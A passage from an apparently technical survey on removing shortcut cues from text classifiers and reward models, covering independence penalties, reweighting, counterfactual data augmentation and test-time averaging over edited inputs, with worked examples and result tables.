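The conditional penalty matches the anticausal graph, so in theory it should also work. Makar and colleagues conjecture that it does worse because dividing a small batch by label leaves few examples to compare. When they varied the batch size on the water birds data, the conditional penalty was much less accurate than the full method at a batch size of 16, and its AUROC varied more between runs at every size.

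Makar and D'Amour found further support in the X-ray data, where the conditional penalty's MMD on the training data poorly predicted its MMD on the test data. For any new application, they suggest comparing the MMD on training and validation data, and switching to the weighted penalty if the gap is large.

However, weighting does not create the missing examples. In Makar and D'Amour's X-ray data, a batch of 64 contains about two men with pneumonia, so the weighted penalty still depends on those two images, each with a weight of 6.6. They acknowledge that very uneven groups make the weighted penalty unstable too.

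The comparison also changes both the penalty and the loss. The models with the conditional penalty used the unweighted loss, which still rewards reliance on sex, so their lower scores may come partly from the loss. Combining a conditional penalty with a weighted loss would separate the two explanations.

### Several shortcuts

The original method handles a single known binary cue. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, start from a long list of auxiliary labels and identify which ones mark shortcuts. In a retinal scan, camera quality marks a shortcut because it affects the image. A patient's sugar intake may affect the disease without otherwise changing the image, so it would not mark one.

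The method drops an auxiliary label if it is independent of Y given all the other auxiliary labels. It keeps each remaining label only if the image still carries information about that label once Y and the other labels are known. These tests work badly on raw images, so the method first trains a network to predict the auxiliary labels from the image and runs the tests on the network's predictions. In a version of the water-bird task with two shortcuts and ten irrelevant labels, testing the predictions found both shortcuts in all ten runs. Testing the raw images found both in one run and only one shortcut in the other nine.

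A short list of auxiliary labels matters because the weights require every combination of label and cues to occur in the data. The number of combinations grows from four with two binary labels to 4,096 with twelve.

To compute weights for cues of any type, Zheng and Makar shuffle the labels among the examples and train a classifier to tell the shuffled pairs of label and cue from the real ones. Each pair's weight is the classifier's odds that it is shuffled. Positive reviews of Mexican restaurants make up 25% of shuffled pairs and 2.5% of real ones, so their weight is again 10. Zheng and Makar also replace the MMD with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, the unconditional counterpart of the HSCIC, which can handle cues with many values.

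Zheng and Makar's method did best on the water birds when the association was reversed. On grading diabetic eye disease, with an artificial camera mark as the shortcut, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training and 0.68 for weighting alone. They describe this as vastly better, but the 0.03 lead over ordinary training is only slightly larger than the standard error of their method's score, 0.026.

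Removing some shortcuts and missing others can make a model worse on particular groups. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves this for a linear model trained on edited inputs, and the arithmetic is the same for reweighting on one cue. Suppose that exclamation marks match sentiment in 80% of the restaurant reviews, independently of the other features given the sentiment. They add ±1.39 to the log-odds, alongside ±2.20 for content and ±2.94 for cuisine. Take reviews in which only the cuisine points the wrong way:

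- With no cue removed, the evidence for the right answer is 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.64, so the model is right.
- With the exclamation marks removed, it is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75, so the model is wrong.

The exclamation marks had been cancelling part of the error from cuisine. Removing cuisine instead would leave a margin of at least 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81. The model would still use exclamation marks, but it would correctly classify every review with an accurate content word. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as more shortcuts are removed, so removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy only on groups that were doing better than the worst one.

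### When auxiliary labels are wrong

Errors in the auxiliary labels do the most harm where the weights are largest. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) derive how much association remains if a share p of the recorded cues is flipped at random. Their formula gives the following for the restaurant data:

| Cuisine recorded wrongly | Cuisine matches sentiment after weighting | Log-odds from cuisine |
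|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 75% | ±1.09 |
| 10% | 84% | ±1.63 |
| 20% | 91% | ±2.27 |
| 50% | 95% | ±2.94 |

When 5% of the cuisine labels are wrong, half of the positive reviews recorded as Mexican are actually of Indian restaurants, and they receive the large weight meant for the rare cases. At 20%, cuisine again counts for more than the content word's 2.20, so the weighted model classifies reviews the same way as an unweighted one. Stromberg and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that accuracy on the worst group falls smoothly to the level of ordinary training as the error rate approaches 50%.

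RAD, an alternative, does not use the recorded cues. It first trains a heavily restricted model that should learn only the shortcut. It then treats the examples this model gets wrong as the rare ones and gives them more weight when it retrains the final layer of the main network. On photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, once 10% of the gender records were wrong, RAD did better than methods that used them.

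RAD would work well on the restaurant data, where cuisine is the best single predictor and a model that follows it fails on exactly the rare reviews where cuisine doesn't match sentiment. If cuisine matched sentiment in only 80% of reviews, the restricted model would probably learn to use the content word instead. RAD would then give extra weight to reviews whose content word is misleading, and the main model would learn to rely on that word less.

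### When auxiliary labels are missing

When some examples have no recorded cue, the simplest response is to drop them, but the remaining examples may not be representative. *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* (2021) instead uses two auxiliary models to estimate the MMD that complete data would have given. The estimate is consistent if either model can be learned, but the method needs large batches, of 1,500 and 4,000 in the experiments. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) trains a model on a small annotated set and uses its predictions as the missing labels, which brings back the problem of wrong labels.

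Other methods use cue labels only to guide or check training. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set with reliable cue labels to learn a weight for each example. Its accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels outside that set were wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) needs cue labels only for validation, and on several benchmarks it matched or beat methods that had them for all the training data.

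*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) trains without any shortcut labels. Such a method must make some assumption in place of the labels because, as Alavi points out, two causal models can generate identical training data but differ in which feature is stable. For example, Grunenwald and colleagues note that an earlier approach assumes spurious features are easier to learn than relevant ones.

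## Making counterfactual edits and training on them

Penalties and weights rely on the texts already in a dataset. If positive reviews of Mexican restaurants are rare, researchers can also write more of them. This is called counterfactual data augmentation, and what a model learns from it depends on what the edits change.

### Cue edits and label-changing edits

A cue edit changes the cue and keeps the label. In the restaurant data, it turns a positive review of an Indian restaurant into a positive review of a Mexican one. Once every review has such a copy, cuisine no longer predicts sentiment, so the best predictor uses only the content, as it did after weighting. Training on cue edits makes a model invariant only to the cue that someone chose to edit.

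A label-changing edit changes what determines the label and keeps the rest. For example, it might turn praise for an Indian restaurant into a complaint about the same restaurant, with a negative label. Training on the edit teaches the model to be sensitive to the edited words. It can also weaken a cue that nobody has named, because "Indian" now appears with both labels. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) relied on this effect in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. In their film review data, the word "horror" was associated with negative opinions, and people who rewrote a negative horror review as a positive one left the word in place.

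This makes cuisine useless for prediction if the edited content words match the new label 90% of the time, as the original ones do. If the edited words always match the new label, cuisine keeps some influence, because misleading praise then occurs only in the original reviews, where most dissatisfied diners ate at Mexican restaurants. For a review containing praise, the best predictor gives a 0.994 probability of positive sentiment if the restaurant is Indian and 0.913 if it is Mexican. That difference of 0.08 is much smaller than the original 0.67, but the predictor is still not invariant.

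### Who writes the edits

The simplest way to make counterfactual edits is with a program that swaps words from a list. Kaushik and colleagues describe an early one that swapped gendered words, so that "the doctor ran because he is late" became "the doctor ran because she is late". It did not change names, so it could leave "John" in a sentence and refer to him as "she". Later programs also swapped first names, and for languages such as Spanish they had to adjust every word that agrees with the changed noun. Word lists are little use for a cue like enthusiasm, which affects more than individual words.

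Kaushik and colleagues instead hired crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers replaced adjectives, added sarcasm, changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", or wrote that a film's world "is supposed to be fantastic" where the original had said it was. A revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. When two workers revised the same review, they both changed, on average, only 25.5% of the places that either of them changed, so a review has many possible counterfactual versions.

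Language models have made rewriting text cheap. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice each for roughly $60, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite.

Some recent methods point the language model to particular cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) looks for two-word phrases strongly associated with one label in natural language inference. A language model then rewrites the premise so that a hypothesis containing one of these phrases gets a different label. *SALAD* (2025) uses a simpler prompt that lists the words most likely to determine the label, chosen by part of speech. *UNMASK* (2026) uses one model to propose possible shortcuts and another to write the edits.

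### Checking the edits

A usable edit changes its target, has the intended effect on the label and leaves everything else unchanged. People can check the label directly. For their natural language inference data, Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers judge each edited pair and discarded about 9% of the data.

A common automatic check is the label flip rate, the share of edits that change a model's prediction. *iFlip* (2026) uses it to evaluate edits meant to explain a model's decisions. It suits that purpose, but it is a poor check on training data if the model relies on the cue. For example, the best predictor on the original restaurant data never changes its predicted class after a content edit and always does after a cuisine edit. Judged by its flip rate, every valid label-changing edit would be a failure and every cue edit a success. The judge should therefore be a person or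 a model that does not rely on the cue. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) studies how to choose a judge.

Checking that nothing else changed is harder. *iFlip* measures how similar the two texts are in meaning and how fluent the edited one is, but neither score shows which features changed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it adds or removes the target feature while preserving the rest. One judge, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, so its ratings may be too generous. *DynaCF* (2026) specifies in advance what an edit must preserve. For example, an edit that removes wordy comments from code must keep warnings and notes on edge cases, because these are part of the answer's content.

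Some side effects of editing are visible only across a whole set of edits. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited film reviews from original ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For inference pairs, it did about as well as always giving the more common answer. A model that can recognise edited texts could treat them differently from ordinary ones, and so learn less from them about ordinary texts.

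### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

Side effects also distort measurements. Reber and colleagues studied how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute of a response, such as its sentiment. They found that GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change only the attribute. Comparing the scores of the original and the rewrite then measures the combined effect of the attribute and the spelling.

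Their method, RATE, rewrites the text a second time to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewrites. Let R(y) be the score of response y, and Re(y, w) a rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. If the original has the attribute, the two estimates of its effect are

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

One test measured how a reward model's score for a film review changes when the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. A misspelled review starting with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening "It" but not the mistakes, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the score. The double-rewrite estimate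 compares the two rewrites, neither of which has the spelling mistakes, and gives 0.

The researchers then added more and more spelling mistakes to the reviews that started with a vowel. The single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores both became increasingly negative, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the other effects without interacting with them. The first assumption fails if, for example, the model lengthens a review when making it positive but not when making it negative. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as sentiment, and the estimate combines both effects.

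The correction also applies only to averages, so an estimate of zero does not establish counterfactual invariance.

Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found that plain comparisons of average scores gave much larger estimates of length's effect than RATE did. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from the way it was measured.

### The first crowd-edited datasets

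In their main experiment, Kaushik and colleagues used 1,707 film reviews for training, each paired with an edited version that had the opposite label. The table gives accuracy on original and edited test reviews for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier that gives each word a weight.

| Training reviews | SVM: original | SVM: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
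|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones, because the workers had left in place many of the words it relied on. Adding the edited reviews to the training data fixed this, and accuracy on original reviews was less than two percentage points lower than with the same amount of unedited data.

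High accuracy on edited reviews is weak evidence of general robustness, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. Results on other kinds of text are more informative. With equal amounts of training data, training on the edited data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 4.1 on Yelp and 3.6 on tweets.

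For language inference, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs was 44.6% accurate on pairs with edited premises, and training on 500,000 ordinary pairs raised this only to 54.3%. Training on a mix of original and edited pairs, 8,300 in total, raised it to 64.6%, but this model was 73.5% accurate on ordinary pairs, compared with 77.8% for the model trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on inference data from other sources.

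### An explanation of the gains

A year later, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed a reason why label-changing edits work. Suppose a feature x₁ causes the label y, and a second feature x₂ does not, but a common cause makes x₁ and x₂ correlated. A linear model that observes x₁ exactly gives x₂ no weight. If it observes x₁ with added noise of variance v, and every other coefficient and variance in the model is 1, the weights become

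x₁: 3/(3 + 2v)  x₂: v/(3 + 2v).

With v = 1, these are 0.6 and 0.2. The model uses x₂ to recover information about x₁ that the noisy measurement of x₁ lacks. A network that has learned an imperfect representation of sentiment from limited data is in a similar position, even though review text is not literally noisy. Changing x₁ by hand breaks its link with x₂, so x₂ no longer helps the model estimate x₁.

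If the label causes the text, a model will generally use both features even without noise. The editor then has to write what the reviewer would have written if they had held the opposite opinion, which again breaks the link between x₂ and the label.

If this account is right, damaging the words people edit should reduce accuracy most on unfamiliar data, where other cues are less reliable. The researchers tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. The table shows the change in accuracy after they replaced all the words in a group.

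| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Those the workers edited | about −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | All the others | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Those the workers edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All the others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The results fit the prediction. The pattern did not appear when the researchers instead chose words by their attention weights in a neural network, so people had identified something that this automatic method missed.

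### Edited inference data that did not help

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether adding edited examples to inference data helps more than adding the same number of ordinary ones. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on either Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited pairs or 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source, SNLI. They then tested it on MNLI, which draws on a wider range of texts. RoBERTa did better with the original and edited pairs together than with the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than with the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

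Huang and colleagues point to the edited set's lack of variety. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because a minimal edit repeats most of the original. They argue that if making an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

Joshi and He (2021) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on counterfactual edits can teach a model to ignore features that matter if the edits don't change them. In one of their examples, the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the premise. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". If every edit changes only the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so the model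 learns to ignore it.

The same thing can happen in the restaurant data. Suppose each review has two content words and the editors change only one. The unchanged word then agrees with the label in the original and disagrees with it in the edited copy, so it matches the label half the time. It becomes as useless for prediction as the cuisine, and training discards both.

Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one type at a time. The columns give its accuracy on edits of each type.

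| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on single-word replacements or insertions helped with edits of the same type but hurt with other types. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, carried over better to other types. Narrow edits do not always do harm, though. On BoolQ, a question-answering dataset, training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Including more types of edit without adding examples raised accuracy on MNLI.

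Edits can also strengthen a cue. Workers often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, which tied negation words more closely to the contradiction label. Models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate on MNLI pairs that have a negated hypothesis but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues also found that training on edited data made models worse on a negation test.

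### Edits that guess the writer's circumstances

A fluent cue edit can also be the wrong counterfactual. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give an example with helpfulness ratings, where the cue is the reviewer's sentiment. Ninety percent of the reviewers are straightforward and write positively about products they like. The other 10% are sarcastic, and write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about ones they like.

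An editor who sees a positive review will assume the writer liked the product, which is right 90% of the time, and write a negative version. But if the writer was sarcastic, the version with the opposite sentiment would be neutral. Training on the edit teaches the model to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but the edit leaves out the neutral version.

The example works only if the editor never sees neutral reviews. Every neutral review comes from a sarcastic writer who liked the product. An editor who understood this would write a positive version, which would link the three tones. Mouli and colleagues also give a linear example for their general theorem that guessing the most likely circumstances does not guarantee invariance. They recommend giving editors several plausible circumstances to write for, but did not test the effect on trained models.

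### Edits guided by causal structure

Records about the writer can reduce the guessing. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies hospital notes, where the cue is the caregiver who wrote the note. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model told to imitate this caregiver's style might add invented blood pressure readings to another patient's note, because it cannot separate the caregiver's style from the kind of patients the caregiver sees.

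The CATO method uses other data, such as medications and laboratory results, to find similar patients. One version asks a language model to rewrite the original note in the target caregiver's style, using notes that caregiver wrote about similar patients as examples. The other version works on the network's numerical representations of the notes. It takes a similar patient whose final note the target caregiver wrote, measures how the representation changed from an earlier note to the final one, and adds that change to the representation of the original patient's earlier note. This assumes that a caregiver would have changed both patients' notes in the same way.

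CATO raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training when predicting medical conditions from notes written at other hospitals. It also did better than weighting, the MMD penalty and IRM, but it used patient data that these methods did not, so its advantage may come partly from that data.

The researchers repeated the comparison on restaurant ratings. They selected training reviews so that mentioning food was associated with the rating, and tested on data in which that association was different.

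| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.64 |
| Weighting | 0.68 |
| Extra reviews from a language model, without matching | 0.62 |
| CATO | 0.75 |

Adding unguided text from a language model gave worse results than adding no text. In simulations where the cue and label were strongly associated, counterfactual edits did better than the alternatives even when they moved the cue only about a fifth of the way to its new value.

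Feder and colleagues also explain why training on correct cue edits needs less data than weighting. Weighting the restaurant data reduced 10,000 reviews to the equivalent of 1,900, because a few rare reviews carried half the weight. With correct edits, every review counts equally. The edited copies add no information about how content relates to sentiment, so 10,000 reviews and their copies are still equivalent to 10,000 reviews.

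### Why the findings differ

For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues found gains on other kinds of text with equal amounts of data. For inference, their gains were on edited pairs, and Huang and colleagues found no gain elsewhere. The difference between the tasks is a likely reason for these mixed results. A film review expresses an opinion in many places, so an editor has to change several of them. In an inference pair, changing one word can reverse the label and leave the other relevant words untouched.

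The benefit of edited data also depends on the amount of data and the model. Joshi and He found that training on edited inference data gave better results on MNLI than training on ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, only the ordinary data kept adding variety. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the full edited set and 59.7% with ordinary data. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% and 73.8%. A stronger model may already have learned much of what it could learn from the edits.

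Feder and colleagues' success is consistent with this, because they edited cues to target a known association. Label-changing edits remove unnamed cues only as a side effect, and can remove useful features the same way.

### Edits written by language models

Early machine edits were not good enough to replace human edits. In their 2020 study, Kaushik and colleagues used four systems to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. BERT trained with the machine edits was 62% to 78% accurate on Amazon reviews, compared with 83% with human edits and 80% with extra unedited reviews.

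Later systems did better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes to get more varied text, and its edits outperformed human ones in some settings. In *CREST* (2023), adding valid machine edits equal to 4% of a film review dataset improved accuracy on every outside dataset and helped more than human edits did. When the share rose to 85%, accuracy on the outside datasets began to fall.

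More recent work has extended the method to other languages and to reward models. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested edits by language models in several languages. On the SIB200 classification benchmark, training on these edits generally made models more accurate on human-annotated counterfactual texts. Translating the edits into each language worked noticeably better than using English edits alone, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

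For reward models, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) targets specific biases with its edits, because generic edits can be too similar to one another to help. *DynaCF* repeatedly tests the reward model during training with edits to tone and formatting, and reweights the examples based on how sensitive the model is to these edits.

The Crome method, which raised reward model accuracy in 2025, also addresses imperfect rewriting. Besides pairing answers with an unrelated question, Srivastava and colleagues had a language model make an answer worse and then restore its quality. They trained the reward model to score the original and the restored answer equally. If the restoration succeeds, any remaining differences are side effects of rewriting, and the reward model learns to ignore them. RATE uses a second rewrite for a similar reason, but to correct a measurement. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge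 that some superficial features change whenever quality does, and say this part of the method needs more work.

Most of this research trains classifiers or reward models. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that using counterfactual edits to fine-tune large language models themselves has received little attention.

### Edits compared with independence penalties

| | Cue edits | Label-changing edits | Independence penalties |
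|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | How the text would read with another cue | Every feature that determines the label | The causal graph |
| Main cost | Writing and checking texts | Writing and checking texts | Recording the cue, and batches large enough to compare groups |
| What a test can show | How often changing the cue changes a prediction | How often changing the label changes a prediction | Whether predictions have the same distribution for each cue value |

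Accurate cue edits work whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and whether confounding or selection links the label to the cue. The editor still has to know what else the cue influences. If making a review less enthusiastic also shortens it, the old helpfulness label may be wrong for the edited review, since readers might have voted differently on a shorter one.

Adding cue edits to the training data does not directly penalise a model for changing its prediction when the cue is edited. The two-word predictor from earlier, which reads a different content word for each cuisine, is as accurate on the edited copies as on the original reviews. A predictor that always reads the first word has the same accuracy, so neither the error rate nor a conditional penalty favours it over the two-word predictor. To separate them, training has to compare the predictions for each review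 and its edited copy and penalise any difference.

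## Averaging over counterfactual edits at prediction time

Retraining a model requires labelled data and access to the model's weights, and most people who use large language models have neither. Matton and colleagues proposed counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA) in October 2026 for these users. It leaves the trained model as it is. An editor, usually another language model, rewrites each input once for every value of the cue. The trained model makes a prediction for each version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

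f(x) = Σ_z w_z(x) · m(x_z).

Here x_z is the version of the text x with cue z, m is the model's predicted probability that Y = 1, and the weights w_z add up to 1.

### Why the average is invariant

A review praising an Indian restaurant and its Mexican counterpart have the same two versions, one for each cuisine. If the weights don't depend on which cuisine the original mentioned, both reviews get the same average prediction, however heavily the model relies on cuisine. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* proves, for its fairness setting, that averaging this way makes any trained model's predictions invariant if the edits are exact. The two-word predictor uses a different content word for each cuisine, but its equally weighted average is (C₁ + C₂)/2 for both reviews.

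Averaging cannot add information that the model doesn't use. A model that relies on cuisine alone predicts 0.95 for one version and 0.05 for the other, so the equally weighted average is 0.5 for every review.

### The optimal weights

In the anticausal graph that Makar and colleagues use, the best risk-invariant predictor is P(Y = 1 | c), where c is the content that the cue does not influence. The law of total probability splits it by cue:

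P(Y = 1 | c) = Σ_z P(Z = z | c) · P(Y = 1 | c, z).

The last factor is what a well-trained model predicts for the version with cue z. The optimal weight for that version is therefore P(Z = z | c), the share of training texts with content c that had cue z. In the restaurant data, 86% of reviews containing praise were of Indian restaurants, so for praise the Indian version gets a weight of 0.86 and the other version gets 0.14. For complaints, the weights are reversed.

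| Content | Indian version | Mexican version | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.994 | 0.321 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Complaint | 0.679 | 0.006 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* earlier derived a similar formula that weights each version by how often its cue occurs overall. This weighting is optimal if cue and content are independent, but in the restaurant data they are associated. The formula would weight both versions equally there, because each cuisine appears in half the reviews.

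### Equal and other fixed weights

The optimal weights depend on the training data, which users of a model rarely have. Equal weights can be used without it, and in the restaurant data they lead to the same classifications as the optimal ones. But they give reviews containing praise a 66% probability of being positive, when 90% of those reviews are. This raises the log loss to 0.48, from 0.33 with the optimal weights.

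Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any weights that are the same for every text ranks the texts in the same order as the optimal predictor. In their graph, changing the cue only adds a constant to the log-odds, so the prediction for each version rises with the evidence from the content, and so does the average. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it is also optimal, but accuracy may not be. For example, putting all the weight on the Mexican version gives 0.321 for praise and 0.006 for complaints. The order is right, but both count as negative at a threshold of 0.5.

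Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would give exactly 0.90 and 0.10 here, because the cue's two contributions, +2.94 and −2.94, cancel. When the contributions don't cancel, every prediction is off by the same amount in log-odds.

Some existing techniques are special cases of averaging with fixed weights. Models that judge which of two responses is better often favour the response in one position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) removes this bias by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) has the model rewrite a prompt to leave out the user's opinion before answering, which puts all the weight on one neutral version. On factual questions that came with an opinion, this method reached 80.3% accuracy, close to the accuracy on prompts that never contained one.

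### Estimating the weights from text likelihoods

A language model also assigns a probability to the text itself, and Matton and colleagues use these probabilities to estimate the optimal weights. Each version's weight is its probability divided by the total for all versions. In the restaurant data, praise of an Indian restaurant makes up 43% of reviews and praise of a Mexican one makes up 7%, so a model that had learned these frequencies would give the Indian version a weight of 0.43/(0.43 + 0.07) = 0.86.

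This requires that the model's text probabilities match the training distribution and that the edited versions differ in probability only because of the cue. The second assumption is easy to violate, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so one awkward phrase can lower it greatly. If the editor's rewrites are always ten times less likely than natural text, the weights favour whichever cuisine the original mentioned. The prediction for praise is then 0.98 if the original review was of an Indian restaurant and 0.58 if it was of a Mexican one, so the predictor is no longer invariant.

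Matton and colleagues therefore run three tests on a batch of unlabelled texts, and use equal weights if any of them fails.

The first test measures how far changing the cue moves the model's log-odds on average. If the largest such shift is below 0.5, all weightings give nearly the same prediction, and estimating the weights isn't worth the risk. In the restaurant data the shift is 5.89.

Another test checks whether the weights have collapsed onto one cue value, which can happen if the editor writes more natural text for that value. The weights fail if the median weight for any value is above 0.8. Correct weights can also fail. For example, if slightly more than half of a batch of restaurant reviews contain praise, the median weight for "Indian" is 0.86.

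The last test checks whether the text probabilities and the predictions reflect the same association. If the word "Indian" makes the model's predictions more positive, the model should also assign a relatively higher probability to the Indian version when the content is positive. The test fails if the rank correlation between the two is below 0.5.

The thresholds are strict because, in theory, rejecting good weights affects only the confidence of the predictions, while accepting bad ones can also damage the ranking.

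### Grading mathematics and classifying occupations

Matton and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The cue was a sentence at the end in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect, or expressed uncertainty. In the other task, the models decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was gender.

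In the fine-tuning data, 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones came with the opinion "incorrect", and 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men. The test data reversed these associations. The table gives the AUROC on the reversed data, averaged over the six models. Some models learned to predict the input text as well as the label ("all tokens"), and others only the label.

| Method | Maths: no fine-tuning | Maths: all tokens | Maths: label only | Occupation: no fine-tuning | Occupation: all tokens | Occupation: label only |
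|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 0.113 | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.762 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.609 | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.792 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood weights | 0.621 | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Weights chosen by the tests | 0.609 | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.792 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | – | 0.688 | 0.791 | – | 0.938 | 0.945 |

Even without fine-tuning, the models followed the user's opinion so closely that their AUROC on maths was far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Averaging raised it to 0.609, which reversed most of the loss, but the models still graded poorly. Gender had little effect on these models, so averaging had little to correct.

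Likelihood weights did best when the models had been trained to predict the text. When the models had been trained to predict only the labels, their text probabilities had not been fitted to the training data, and likelihood weights did much worse than equal weights on occupations. The tests selected equal weights in all of these label-only cases, without using information about how the models had been trained.

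The maths results also support the claim about fixed weights. After all-token fine-tuning, using only the "unsure" version gave an AUROC of 0.700, the same as equal weights. But its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.447, compared with 0.153 for equal weights. In training, "unsure" had mostly accompanied correct solutions, so the model overestimated the probability that solutions with that sentence were correct.

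In that setting, CTTA even beat fine-tuning on balanced data. Matton and colleagues suggest that likelihood weights carry extra information about the label, because the model assigns the opinion "correct" a higher probability after a solution that looks correct. This cannot explain why CTTA with equal weights also did slightly better than fine-tuning. Averaging several predictions may help on its own, since it raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.724 for models trained on data in which opinion and correctness were unrelated.

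When the association stayed as it was in training, CTTA did worse than the unedited all-token models, scoring 0.725 on maths and 0.921 on occupations, compared with their 0.961 and 0.988.

The occupation results may overstate how well CTTA works on ordinary text. Few paralegals in the source data were men, so Matton and colleagues created most of the reversed test set by changing the gender in existing biographies with the same editor that CTTA uses. They also left out paralegal biographies that the editor could not rewrite for both genders.

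### Out-of-context prompting

An earlier method, out-of-context prompting, doesn't use a separate editor. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, have the model itself rewrite the text to hide the cue, rewrite it again with a randomly chosen cue value, and then predict the label. They usually repeat this three times and take a majority vote.

Because each rewrite is random, the method is designed only for distributional invariance, given some recorded property S such as the label. Two texts that differ only in the cue can still get different predictions, because their rewrites may differ in other details. Cotta and Maddison show that the guarantee approaches invariance for individual texts as S captures more of what determines the text. In a test with GPT-4o mini, giving the rewriting model more background facts generally made predictions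 more consistent, but not fully consistent.

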